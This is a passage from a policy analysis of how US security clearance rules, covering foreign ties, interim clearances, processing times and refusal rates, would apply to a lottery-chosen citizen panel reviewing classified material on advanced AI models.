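Applicants with ties to China thus fared worse while others fared better, including those with ties to two other hostile governments. The figures come from published contractor decisions, so they leave out people approved without a dispute. They also group applicants by foreign ties rather than birthplace or ancestry, and don't show whether applicants with Chinese ties had closer relatives or larger investments abroad than the rest. They are good evidence that the country matters, but weaker evidence of bias against naturalized citizens as such.

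Suspicion about foreign contacts can be mistaken. Wei Su, an Army scientist educated in China, had held a Top Secret clearance for 24 years when the Defense Department revoked it in 2016, claiming that he had not fully disclosed contacts with two former classmates. The Office of Personnel Management later corrected its investigators' reports to show that he had fully disclosed them. In May 2018 the Defense Department wrote that its earlier letters "are not accurate and are hereby rescinded", but Su had already retired.

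There is less evidence about waiting times. The professor waited almost three years from application to approval. The linguist waited more than 15 months for his refusal, and a government shutdown caused about six weeks of that delay. Both cases were contested, and without similar applicants born in the United States for comparison, they can't show that naturalized citizens wait longer. Longer waits would not be surprising, since investigators have more relatives and foreign travel to check.

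### The counterintelligence argument

The government's main argument is that a decent person may still give in when someone threatens their family. The Appeal Board notes that people have committed espionage for many reasons, including threats against someone they love. An adjudicator cannot know in advance how Mei would react if an official visited her parents, and Mei may not know either. If she gave in, the government might not find out until long after she had disclosed the secret.

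Foreign intelligence services also target Americans. In July 2019, the FBI's director told senators that the bureau was investigating more than 1,000 attempted thefts of intellectual property, almost all of which led back to China. Advanced AI would be an obvious target, so a foreign service might well be interested in a panel whose members' names were public. But those investigations concerned commercial secrets as well as government ones, and the total does not show how many involved pressure on relatives.

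The record of convicted spies gives little support to the argument about threats. Herbig found that coercion was not a strong motive in any of 141 convictions for espionage and related crimes between 1980 and 2015. Mark Zaid, the clearance lawyer, said the threat was logical but not real. Twenty-two of the 141 convictions involved China, and at least 12 of those 22 people were not ethnic Chinese, according to Jeremy Wu, a retired federal official.

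Zaid's conclusion is too strong. Convictions don't include spies who were never caught, and the rule may have prevented some cases by keeping people with vulnerable relatives away from secrets. But more than half of the applicants with Chinese ties in Bloomberg's figures for 2000 to 2009 were approved, so if threats against relatives were a common and effective method, one might expect at least a few known cases.

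Divided loyalty has more evidence behind it, since it motivated nearly as many of Herbig's more recent offenders as money did. The Center for Immigration Studies' *The Rocha Spy Case* describes a naturalized US diplomat whom Cuban intelligence appears to have recruited before he became a citizen. But counting foreign relatives is a crude way to find people like him. Judges also did not question the loyalty of the husband or the linguist, whose cases they decided on other grounds.

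The rule can also keep out people the government needs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Influence and Security Clearance Determinations* warned that the best linguists and regional experts almost always have relationships in the places they know. An AI panel would have a similar problem if its work included Chinese models, because members who could read the developers' documents would be among the least likely to get a clearance. An agency could approve someone like Mei with an exception, perhaps by keeping her away from intelligence about China, but then she wouldn't see the material she could help with most.

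## Interim clearances and temporary access

Some panelists could see classified material long before their investigations ended, because an agency can grant an interim clearance after early checks and withdraw it if investigators find a problem. Several other arrangements, which are easy to confuse with an interim clearance, also let people start work or see classified material without a full investigation.

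| Arrangement | What the person may do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Interim clearance | Read classified information up to a set level, with exceptions | Normally up to a year |
| Preliminary determination | Start work, but without access to classified information | Until the final decision |
| One-time access | Read material one level above their existing eligibility | A short project, course or visit |
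| Emergency disclosure | Learn specific facts despite having no eligibility | The emergency |

### How officials decide

Security Executive Agent Directive 8, *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets the rules across the executive branch for "temporary eligibility," which most people still call an interim clearance. Agencies may grant it when they determine that doing so is in the national security interest.

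Under the federal rules for contractors, published online in the eCFR, an agency may grant an interim clearance only to a US citizen, and only if there is no evidence of adverse information that calls the person's eligibility into question. An applicant who fails this test can still get a final clearance. Denise, the nurse with medical bills, could eventually show an adjudicator ten months of payments to the hospital. But an official deciding on an interim clearance would mainly see three bills in collection, and would probably wait for the investigation.

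Contractors' employees don't apply separately for an interim clearance, because DCSA's adjudicators routinely consider every contractor applicant for one as the investigation begins, according to the agency's *Interim Clearances*. They review the SF-86 and other government records and apply the same "clearly consistent" standard as for a final clearance. A panelist who worked directly for an agency as a consultant would fall outside this program, because the regulation leaves such consultants to the agency's own procedures. ClearanceJobs (2018) notes that the government decides which positions qualify for interim clearances, so a sponsor should settle before the draw whether the panel's seats qualify.

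The early checks are mostly searches of existing records, which don't involve talking to people who know the applicant. The 1997 standards that Directive 8 replaced, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, called for a review of the SF-86, FBI records and two indexes of earlier government investigations. In August 2016 the Defense Department began requiring a National Agency Check, a search of federal records, for interim Secret clearances, according to a timeline hosted by NDIA, a defense industry association.

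An interim clearance is therefore fast. ClearanceJobs' *What is an interim security clearance?* says that one can come 5 to 10 days after the agency receives a properly completed SF-86. By comparison, ClearanceJobs reported that contractors' final clearances recently took an average of 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret. But Jones, in *Interim Security Clearance*, warns that there is no reliable figure for how long interim clearances take. The 5 to 10 days probably describe a simple case at an efficient agency.

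### What an interim clearance opens

An interim Secret clearance gives access to ordinary Secret information, just as a final one does. It does not cover Restricted Data (the nuclear weapons category), NATO information or communications security material, such as the codes that protect government messages. An interim Top Secret clearance covers ordinary Top Secret information. It covers those three special categories only up to the Secret level, and only if the holder has a final Secret clearance from an earlier investigation, which a first-time panelist wouldn't have.

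For compartmented information and special access programs, the authority that grants access decides whether an interim clearance is enough. In its first month, a new panel might be able to read a Secret report on a model's hacking ability, but not a report containing Restricted Data on what the model can reveal about nuclear weapon design. If the panel had to advise on the model's release that month, it would lack some of the most serious evidence.

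An interim clearance lasts no more than a year unless the responsible agency approves a longer period. The U.S. Air Force's personnel security manual, *DoDM 5200.02_AFMAN 16-1405* (2018), requires officials to confirm that the contracting agency has a valid need before they extend a contractor's interim clearance past a year.

A panelist with a six-month term could therefore serve all of it on an interim clearance. If her case took as long as the average contractor's, the final decision would come at about the time she left office. She would have passed only the early checks before seeing classified information, although investigators might still find a problem during her term.

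### Why a declined interim brings no appeal

When officials decline to grant an interim clearance, the investigation continues, and the person can still receive a final clearance. The Defense Department replaced the word "declined" in its records with "Eligibility Pending", according to ClearanceJobs.

According to ClearanceJobs, applicants have the right to written reasons, a reply and an appeal only once an agency reaches a final unfavorable decision. An agency may withdraw an interim clearance if derogatory information emerges, and under the contractor regulation this is not a denial or revocation and "may not be appealed". The rule makes sense for most applicants, since a hearing about an interim clearance could easily last longer than the investigation.

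It suits a short-term panelist much less well, because the interim decision may be the only one that affects her service. Theo, the cook who used cannabis last month, and Mei, who calls her parents in China, would probably both have to wait for a final decision. Daniel, whose parents live in Toronto, probably wouldn't. If a panel began classified work with only its interim-cleared members, it would start with a smaller share of debtors, cannabis users and immigrants from certain countries than the general public. Organizers could delay classified sessions until more members had final clearances, but the panel would lose most of the time that interim clearances save.

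The lack of an appeal would also make it easier for a hostile agency to remove a critic. It could withdraw her interim clearance over minor derogatory information, then delay the final decision.

### How often agencies grant them

No agency publishes a current grant rate. The most recent counts appear to be in defense officials' answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee in *Security Clearance Reform* (2018). In fiscal 2017, the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, granted contractors 60,378 interim Secret clearances and 19,112 interim Top Secret clearances. ClearanceJobs reported that the service made 91,967 interim determinations that year.

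If both sources counted the same cases, the service granted interim clearances in about 86 percent of them. The true rate could differ somewhat, since one source may count twice anyone who received both levels. The rate also describes people whom employers had picked for cleared work. Many people with serious debts or a drug habit presumably never apply for such jobs, but a lottery would be as likely to pick them as anyone else.

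### Starting work before vetting ends

A preliminary determination lets someone begin a job while the full investigation continues, but it doesn't let them read anything classified. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, agencies took an average of 11 days to reach one in Moderate Risk cases and 24 days in High Risk cases, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Secret clearances fall in the Moderate Risk category, but the 11-day average covers only the preliminary determination, not the clearance itself.

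The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) describes an interim determination as a decision to accept manageable risk based on partial data, such as a clean form, fingerprints and the checks most likely to reveal problems. The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers in vetting can start before a final decision. Agencies must meet targets of 25 days for Moderate Risk cases and 45 days for most High Risk cases by the end of fiscal 2028, and the average times are already below those targets.

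These figures are less reliable than they look. The council has no central database of preliminary determinations, so it must ask each agency, and only about half responded in the latest round it describes. Agencies also measure the time inconsistently, and the council has limited ability to audit what they submit. Thirty agencies now say they can report the data, up from two in fiscal 2024.

The averages vary widely from quarter to quarter. The Moderate Risk average was 26 days in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, 8 in the second and 11 in the third. The High Risk average has ranged from 17 to 28 days over the last eight quarters. Some of this variation may come from changes in which agencies report. If agencies that keep good records are also faster, the average for the whole government is higher than the published one.

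Even so, a preliminary determination could be useful to a panel, because members could train, read published research and study unclassified company documents while their investigations continued. Theo might have to wait here too, because agencies look for a form that raises no concerns, but an agency can accept more risk when the job doesn't involve classified information.

### One-time and emergency access

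One-time access is also a form of temporary eligibility under Directive 8. USALearning, a government training site, describes it as a way for government personnel on a short project, course or visit to see material one level above their current eligibility. They can get it again only 365 days after the debriefing that ended their last access. A panelist with a Secret clearance might use it to read a single Top Secret annex, if the agency counted her as government personnel. A panelist with no eligibility couldn't use it, because it only raises an existing level.

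In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head authorize disclosure of classified information to people who are not eligible for access, if lives are in imminent danger or the defense of the homeland requires it. Agencies must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. For example, if officials discovered that attackers were using a stolen AI model against hospitals, they could tell an uncleared panel enough for it to act.

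An emergency power would be a poor basis for regular oversight, however, because the agency decides whether an emergency exists and what to disclose, and because most of a panel's work would be preventing emergencies. A panel would probably still want an agreed procedure for urgent briefings, so that officials would not have to work out during a crisis whom they could call.

### The Defense Security Service's letter of 2017

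The best public evidence on the risk of interim clearances comes from Daniel Payne, then director of the Defense Security Service. In September 2017 he said that the backlog of investigations had forced the Defense Department to make riskier use of interim clearances, according to Nextgov's *Murderers, Pedophiles Among Applicants Issued Interim Security Clearances, Defense Official Says* (2017). Representative Elijah Cummings asked him for details, and Payne replied by letter the next month.

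DOHA refused clearances that year to 486 contractor personnel who had received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016. The service had declined to grant interim clearances to 321 of them, about two-thirds, and had granted them to the other 165.

Of the 165 who got through, 151 had existing problems that they had not disclosed and the early checks had missed. The service withdrew 143 of the 165 interim clearances after investigators found new information, usually a lie on the form or other derogatory information.

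Payne described one man who received an interim Secret clearance in 2015 without disclosing that prosecutors had charged him with the felony rape of a child. They later reduced the charge to a misdemeanor, and a court found him guilty. The initial FBI checks missed the arrest, but investigators discovered it by checking with local police. Defense officials told the Senate Intelligence Committee that many jurisdictions do not submit their records to state repositories or the national law enforcement network. A sponsor with a few dozen panelists could reasonably ask for local police checks before granting any interim clearances, even if this took an extra week or two.

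Payne also broke down all 486 refusals by guideline.

| Concern | Refusals that cited it |
|---|---|
| Financial considerations | 378 |
| Personal conduct | 102 |
| Drug use | 66 |
| Criminal conduct | 63 |
| Foreign influence | 33 |
| Foreign preference | 23 |
| Alcohol | 21 |
| Sexual behavior | 3 |
| Psychological conditions | 2 |

The counts add up to 691 because some cases involved several guidelines. They don't show which problems the 165 interim holders had. Jones explains in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* that the 151 got interim clearances because they didn't disclose their problems, but DOHA may have refused them because of the underlying problem, such as a debt, and not because of the silence, as readers often assume.

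Of the 486 refused applicants in the letter, 165 (34 percent) had held an interim clearance. The letter does not give enough information to calculate the failure rate for interim clearances. That would require following everyone who received one in a given period until their case ended.

Payne mentioned about 200,000 interim decisions over the previous three years, but that total includes applicants whom the service declined. With more than 700,000 investigations waiting, many interim holders also had no final decision yet. Others had probably left their jobs, which normally ends a case. The 486 refusals cover only part of 2017, because Payne wrote in October. ClearanceJobs suggested that the 165 looked less worrying beside the 2.5 million investigations the government's main investigating bureau conducted in a year. Most of those had nothing to do with interim clearances for contractors,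 so the comparison makes the risk look smaller than the evidence justifies.

Payne also did not report that any of the 165 had leaked or mishandled a secret. A refusal shows that an adjudicator had doubts about someone, which is much weaker evidence of danger than a breach. The letter does show that early checks depend heavily on the applicant's honesty, at least for problems that don't appear in federal databases.

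### White House staff in January 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered interim clearances for new White House staff. In *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the White House Counsel to list the personnel who would immediately receive interim Top Secret clearances with compartmented access for up to six months. The Counsel could add names later and revoke anyone's interim clearance "as necessary". The memorandum does not mention any checks that had to be completed first. *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees* (Orpett, 2025) described it as granting the highest level of clearance without full investigations.

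Trump blamed a backlog "created by the Biden Administration", which he said was keeping people out of the White House complex and preventing them from doing their jobs. Lindy Kyzer, a vice president at ClearanceJobs, disputed this in Defense One's *Trump wants a faster security clearance process, too* (2025). She wrote that "backlog" was almost certainly the wrong word, because the FBI did not have a mass of untouched cases, unlike the Office of Personnel Management in 2018, when about 725,000 were pending. After the election, Trump's team had also suggested bypassing the FBI and only later agreed to the usual process, so it may have caused some of the delay itself. On the same day, Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 people who had signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop. Critics took the two orders together as a sign that access depended on the President's favor.

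Kyzer also set out much of the case for the memorandum. She described the President as exercising his constitutional right to grant clearances to the people he wants, without waiting for traditional procedures. The six-month limit implied that staff would still go through an FBI investigation. An incoming administration also needs working staff on its first day, when few of them can have finished vetting.

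The constitutional argument that Trump could issue the order is fairly strong, but it doesn't settle whether he should have. The memorandum does not itself require anyone to complete an investigation, and it granted compartmented access to everyone on the list, whereas the contractor rules leave that decision to the authority responsible for the information. If 151 people could hide problems from the Defense Department's early checks, presumably even more could do so when access is granted from a list with no stated checks.

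The memorandum shows that a President can give people access immediately. A similar order could let 40 randomly chosen citizens see Top Secret test results within days of the draw, including Theo and Mei if the President accepted the risk. But the White House could end that access just as quickly.

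## How long a clearance takes

For April to June 2026, official averages for clearance work ranged from 49 to 243 days. The 49-day average covers only the investigation in Secret-level cases and excludes the slowest tenth. The 243-day average covers a contractor employee's whole wait for a Top Secret clearance and includes every case.

### What the figures measure

Investigation time covers only the investigators' work. End-to-end time also includes initiation, when the agency collects and checks the application, and adjudication. The Performance Accountability Council measures end-to-end time from the day an agency starts collecting information from an applicant to the day a government database records the decision. A panelist without an interim clearance would have to wait that long before reading anything classified.

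For years officials mostly reported the average time for the fastest 90 percent of cases, a measure Congress established in 2004. The council began switching to all cases in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June 2026), which raises the reported average even if cases take no longer than before. Some figures also cover only contractors' employees, while others cover the whole executive branch, including soldiers and civil servants.

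The contractor figures below come from DCSA, as reported by ClearanceJobs, including in its *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The rest come from the Performance Accountability Council, whose latest report covers April to June.

| Average time | Cases counted | Period | Secret | Top Secret | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, end-to-end | All | April–June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | – |
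| Contractors, end-to-end | Fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 156 | 227 | – |
| Whole government, end-to-end | Fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 | 40 and 75 |
| Whole government, end-to-end | Fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 92 | 205 | 40 and 75 |
| DCSA investigations only | All | April–June 2026 | 57 | 82 | 15 and 45 |
| DCSA investigations only | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 | 49 | 67 | 40 and 80 |

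The government-wide end-to-end figures lag a quarter behind the others because ODNI needs time to collect them. For April to June, the council projected 82 days for Secret and 146 for Top Secret, almost the same as the quarter before and about twice as long as the goals. These averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The new goals for investigations apply to all cases, and if the end-to-end goals do too, the real gap is wider.

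The change of method can turn a success into a failure. Counting the fastest 90 percent, Top Secret investigations beat their goal, at 67 days against 80. Counting all of them, they took 82 days against a goal of 45. (A supplement to the council's report gives stricter goals for the old method, 20 days for Secret and 60 for Top Secret.)

The U.S. Intelligence Community gives a longer estimate, telling job applicants that the entire process takes 9 to 12 months on average and that already having a clearance may not speed it up. This estimate runs from the conditional job offer to the final one and includes any polygraph or medical exam. It would be the better guide for a panel if its sponsor put members through the same steps.

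### Why contractors wait longer

From October to December 2025, contractors waited 22 days longer than the government-wide average for a Top Secret clearance and 64 days longer for a Secret clearance. Both sets of figures covered the fastest 90 percent of cases. The latest contractor figures also include the slowest cases, but the government-wide figures do not, so the two averages are no longer directly comparable. Part of the gap between them comes from this change of method.

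The investigation accounts for little of this. From April to June, investigations for Secret clearances averaged 59 days for contractors and 57 days across all of DCSA's cases. For Top Secret clearances, they averaged 97 days for contractors and 82 days across all cases. Adjudication took much longer than the investigation at either level.

| Phase | Secret, contractors | Top Secret, contractors |
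|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

It is not clear why adjudication takes so long. In March, an industry member of a federal advisory committee on contractor security asked DCSA for the root causes of the growing adjudication times (NISPPAC (2026)). One likely factor is that disputed cases spend months in this phase, and the new averages no longer exclude the slowest cases. The average may therefore be well above the typical applicant's wait, but DCSA's presentation, as ClearanceJobs reported it, did not include a median.

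Based on these figures, the average contractor would still wait about 139 days for a Secret clearance and 147 for Top Secret even if the AI tools that DiMolfetta reported on in June cut every investigation to a single day. To shorten the wait further, DCSA would also have to speed up adjudication.

A panelist might not face the same wait as a contractor. Most agencies adjudicate their own employees' cases, so if panelists became special government employees, their wait would depend partly on how quickly the sponsoring agency decides cases. The government-wide average is only a rough guide to that speed because it covers more than 100 agencies and includes many soldiers.

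The process can be much faster for people who already hold a clearance. Within the Defense Department, DCSA took an average of one day to accept a previously vetted person in January to March 2026, and up to two days in the following quarter. This would help a returning panelist or the occasional veteran, but most people chosen by lot would not have been vetted before.

### The slowest cases

Comparing the council's two methods gives an estimate of how long the slowest investigations take. If the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations average 67 days and all of them average 82, the slowest tenth must average about (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1, or 217 days. The same calculation for Secret gives 129 days. Rounding in the published averages could shift either result by about ten days. Applicants in the slowest tenth must then wait for adjudication.

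Cases that reach a DOHA judge take longer still. Three recent refusals by the same judge give the dates of each step.

| Applicant | Applied | Statement of Reasons | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist with family in Iraq | September 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 15.5 months |
| Manager who disputed her car loan | March 2024 | August 2025 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| Materials specialist with debts and unpaid taxes | May 2024 | March 2026 | July 2026 | 26 months |

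In the third case, *ISCR Case No. 25-01267* (Harvey, 2026), the judge refused a clearance to a 35-year-old who had seven unpaid debts totaling $16,516 and also owed $24,864 in federal income tax. An investigator interviewed him about six months after he applied. The longest delay came next, when the government took more than 15 months to send the Statement of Reasons. He replied in eight days, and the judge decided the case about four months later.

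He had admitted most of the awkward facts early. At the interview he told the investigator that an employer had fired him after a drug test, which he had left off his application. Harvey found that concern mitigated but refused him a clearance because of his finances. The published decision does not explain the 15 months.

In the other two cases, too, most of the wait came before the applicant learned the government's objections. The linguist in Harvey's December decision waited more than nine months for his Statement of Reasons and answered it in two days. The manager waited almost 17 months for hers and took about six weeks to reply. After her hearing, Harvey accepted more documents from both sides and kept the record open until April 9, eight days before he ruled.

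A six-month panelist with similar problems would probably finish her term before she received written reasons, let alone a hearing. She could do little to speed up the process beyond replying promptly and having her documents ready.

All three of these are contested contractor cases that ended in refusal, so they are not a random sample. Most applicants never receive a Statement of Reasons. The cases show how long a dispute can last, but not how often disputes happen or how long they take on average. An approval can take even longer, as it did for the Spanish-born professor who waited almost three years.

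### The backlog since 2018

Investigation times depend heavily on how many cases DCSA already has waiting. The worst recent backlog was in 2018, when about 725,000 investigations were pending. That January, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the clearance process on its High-Risk List, partly because of the delays (GAO, *Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). In March, the government began its current reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, and the first phase concentrated on reducing the backlog (Performance Accountability Council, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report*, 2025).

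The number of open investigations fell again during 2025, from 244,000 at the end of 2024 to 109,000 a year later, but waiting times rose at first. The government-wide average for Top Secret was 201 days in April to June 2025 and 220 in the next quarter, then dropped to 148 by early 2026. The averages cover cases that agencies finish in a given quarter, so when investigators close many old cases, the average rises before it falls.

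In early 2026 the council expected the inventory to keep shrinking. It predicted in one report that there would be fewer than 100,000 cases by the end of September, and a supplement gave a target of about 80,000. The inventory grew instead. ClearanceJobs reported high demand for initial investigations since February, including from contractors. The council also cited military requests, seasonal hiring and follow-up on continuous vetting alerts.

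The council published two different inventory totals for April to June. Its main report gives 121,000, up from 101,000 the quarter before. The supplement gives more than 152,000, up from a low of 98,000 in January. It also shows that follow-up investigations of alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. Adding those 27,000 to the main report's 121,000 gives 148,000, close to the supplement's total, so the supplement probably counts this follow-up work and the main report mostly leaves it out.

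That explanation is plausible but not certain, because the main report lists the same follow-up work among the reasons for its own increase, and a note in the supplement describes its inventory as initial cases only. The 121,000 figure is safer for comparisons over time because it continues the series in the council's earlier main reports. But if the larger total better measures investigators' workload, that workload grew by about 55 percent in a few months, not 20 percent.

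Investigations kept getting faster even as the inventory rose. The council treats the inventory as an early sign of future waiting times, so a person who applied in late 2026 might wait longer than the latest averages suggest. In September, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency was still waiting for new staff to be cleared, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

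### How far to trust the numbers

GAO checked clearance data from seven agencies for April to June 2024. It compared the summary statistics that ODNI used for oversight with the agencies' records of individual cases. Of 305 statistics, 118 were inaccurate and another 73 were incomplete. Errors were especially common in the timing figures, affecting 36 of 42.

Most of these errors came from the way DCSA calculated the fastest 90 percent. ODNI instructs agencies to remove the 10 percent of cases with the longest end-to-end times, then use the remaining cases for every average. DCSA instead removed the slowest 10 percent separately for each phase.

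Suppose ten people apply. One has a 300-day investigation, another has a 250-day adjudication, and everything else goes quickly. Under the guidance, an agency would drop only the first person, so the 250-day adjudication would still raise the adjudication average. DCSA would have dropped the long investigation from the investigation average and the long adjudication from the adjudication average, so neither delay would have affected its figures.

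The error lowered the General Services Administration's reported averages from 36 days to 28 for initiation and from 14 days to 8 for adjudication. It also made the Defense Department appear to have met a goal for contractors that it had missed.

DCSA used this method from fiscal 2020 and corrected it for data from fiscal 2025 onward. The averages in the table above should therefore be free of this mistake, and counting all cases avoids it. The older figures for individual phases are too low, so comparisons with 2020 to 2024 probably understate any recent improvement in those phases.

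GAO also found that official figures understated how long a clearance takes, because they counted from the day a person submitted the application and left out the time spent filling it in and correcting it. Officials at five agencies estimated that the form took 3 to 10 days and corrections took 2 to 5, so up to 15 days went uncounted. ODNI planned to include this time from fiscal 2026, and the council's current definition appears to do so. People drawn by lot could easily need more than 10 days for the form, since few would have an old application to copy from.

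GAO did not choose a representative sample of agencies for its audit, although the seven it audited together report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances. It could check whether the statistics matched the case records, but not whether the records were accurate. ODNI neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations, but it objected that it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to audit agencies' data and that making agencies follow new guidance would be difficult.

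Some of the council's recent figures also conflict. Its report for January to March 2026 gave average investigation times of 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret for the fastest 90 percent of cases, and called them the fastest in over a decade. Its next report gave 51 and 90 days for the same quarter. The earlier report said "by the end of the quarter", so its figures may cover only the last few weeks, but its table presented them as results for the whole quarter.

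The government is counting on a new computer system, National Background Investigation Services, to produce better data. It aims to finish developing the system in fiscal 2027, but GAO found that the program still lacked a fully reliable schedule, which could cause further delays.

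## How many randomly chosen adults would be cleared

Of every 100 citizens who were chosen by lottery and agreed to serve, perhaps 50 to 80 would get a clearance. Nobody has tried to clear a randomly chosen group, so this range rests on guesses about how adjudicators would treat problems that are common among adults. Published refusal rates are much lower than the range implies, largely because they cover people who chose to apply and whom an employer had already picked.

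### What the published rates measure

The government publishes no current refusal rate for clearances. The available figures differ about fortyfold, mainly because they count different things.

| Source of the figure | Share refused | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, fiscal 2021 | 0.2% | Denials and revocations among cases of every kind |
| Defense Department, fiscal 2020 | 0.4% | The same |
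| Defense Department, fiscal 2020, first-time cases only | At most 0.6% | Assumes that every refusal came from a first-time case |
| Director of DOHA, March 2026 | About 2% | Applications and reinvestigations without a favorable result |
| Seven intelligence agencies, fiscal 2015 | 0.0% to 8.5% | Denials in first-time cases |

The fiscal 2021 figure comes from the Defense Department's central adjudications office, part of DCSA. Jones reports that the office recorded 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases. These numbers appear in the office's second annual report (DCSA, *DoD CAF (Adjudications) FY21 Year In Review Annual Report now available*, 2022). In July 2026, Jones still called these numbers the closest thing available to a current rate.

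Many of those cases were not applications for a clearance. DCSA's *FY20 Year in Review* (2021) gives a breakdown for the year before, when the office closed 1,025,005 cases. About 614,000 were first-time investigations at the Secret and Top Secret tiers, and 171,000 were reinvestigations. The rest included 106,000 customer service requests, 59,000 checks for low-risk jobs, 42,000 incident reports and 30,000 alerts about people who already had clearances. The department denied or revoked 3,793 clearances that year, according to figures that a lawyer writing for ClearanceJobs obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Even if all of those decisions had been against first-time applicants, their refusal rate would be only 0.6 percent.

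Both years were also unusual. The department had refused or revoked about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019, and the lawyer attributed the drop to the pandemic's effect on security staff. The 1,810 may also be too low. DCSA (2021) showed an industry committee slides that October with contractor refusals broken down by type of case. These add up to 2,529, more than the total for the whole department, but the slides may count proposed refusals or a different period.

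The most recent official figure comes from the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), which report that DOHA's director told the committee in March that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. It is also the least precise, because the minutes give no period or case count. It is roughly consistent with Jones, who reports that in fiscal 2021 the adjudications office sent about 16,380 preliminary letters proposing to deny or revoke eligibility, which is 2 percent of its caseload.

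People who contest a refusal sometimes win. *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2021* (ClearanceJobs, 2022) counted 462 contested cases at DOHA that year, of which 127, or 27 percent, ended in a clearance. *Top Causes of Clearance Denial and Revocation in 2022* (ClearanceJobs, 2023) counted 943 cases the next year and found that drug cases had more than doubled. DOHA's lawyers stop other cases earlier. In the year before the March meeting, they reviewed 1,024 draft Statements of Reasons and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

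### The intelligence agencies' figures

ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives the only refusal rates for named agencies in the table above.

| Agency | First-time applicants denied | Existing clearances revoked at reinvestigation |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| National Security Agency | 6.1% | 2.3% |
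| National Reconnaissance Office | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| FBI | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| State Department | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The CIA's denial rate was 85 times the FBI's at least partly because agencies count denials differently. ODNI explains that the FBI and the State Department may drop an applicant during the suitability review, before the clearance decision, and that these cases do not count as denials. Agencies that weigh everything in the clearance decision report more denials. The higher rates are therefore probably a better guide to how often a full review finds a disqualifying problem, although the CIA's standards may be stricter than a panel would need.

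ODNI then gradually stopped publishing the series. Jones found that ODNI replaced the agencies' names with numbers for fiscal 2016 and 2017 and dropped the section for 2018. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) restored the headings but blacked out the values, and ODNI has released no edition since. A law passed in December 2019 requires the executive branch to report unfavorable decisions to four congressional committees, but not to publish them. At the March 2026 meeting, someone asked whether DCSA would start reporting how many applicants it rejects, but no answer appears in the minutes. Any new figures would need checking, because GAO found that most of the clearance statistics it reviewed were inaccurate or incomplete.

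### Why applicants are not like the public

About 5.4 million people, roughly 2 percent of American adults, were in the national security workforce in October 2022. Most of them chose careers in which they expected an investigation. Someone who uses cannabis every day, or whose parents live in Beijing, has good reason to look for other work. The Performance Accountability Council writes that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government jobs to avoid vetting, and refusal rates don't count them.

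Employers then screen candidates themselves. A contractor that needs a cleared engineer next month has little reason to sponsor one with a recent bankruptcy, and many defense employers test for drugs before starting the clearance paperwork.

DCSA's 2021 slides show 180,800 closed contractor cases, of which 149,300, or 83 percent, ended favorably. Most of the other 31,500 ended without a decision, under headings such as "no action" and "loss of jurisdiction", which usually means that the person no longer had a job that needed a clearance. Some of these people may have quit or lost a job offer because of a problem in their file. A panelist who withdrew for the same reason would not be counted as a refusal but would still leave a seat empty.

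The best argument that the public would be cleared nearly as often as applicants comes from the armed forces. The department closed about 505,000 first-time cases at the Secret tier in fiscal 2020, and many of these people were probably recruits in their late teens and early twenties with no professional background. Very few were refused. But recruiters had already turned away people with serious criminal records or failed drug tests, and an 18-year-old has had little time to run up debts.

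### How common the problems are

The national figures below are rounded and come from different years, some well before 2026. Their imprecision matters less than the much greater uncertainty about what share of people with each problem adjudicators would refuse.

| Trait | Approximate share | Why many would still get a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Not a US citizen | 1 in 10 adults | Few would, so a lottery should draw only from citizens |
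| Debt in collection | 1 in 4 adults with a credit record | Many debts are small, and people can repay or dispute them |
| Illegal drug use in the past month, including cannabis | 1 in 6 people aged 12 or over | Some would stop and build a record of abstinence |
| Illegal drug use in the past year | 1 in 4 people aged 12 or over | Occasional use that has ended is often forgivable |
| Naturalized citizen | 1 in 10 adult citizens | Most countries raise less concern than China or Iran |
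| Felony conviction | 1 in 12 adults | Old offenses count for less |

The citizenship figures follow Census Bureau data from the early 2020s. The debt figure, from about 2022, comes from the Urban Institute, a research organization that analyzes credit bureau records. It leaves out debts that never appear on a credit report, such as some medical bills. It also counts a forgotten $90 phone bill the same as a $20,000 car loan, though an adjudicator would give the phone bill little weight.

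The drug figures come from the 2023 federal National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which counts cannabis as illegal even in states that allow it. Past-month use matters most for a panel because people who report it would probably count as current users when the lottery letter arrived. Some of them use cannabis twice a month, like Theo the cook, and others use it daily and may be unwilling or unable to stop.

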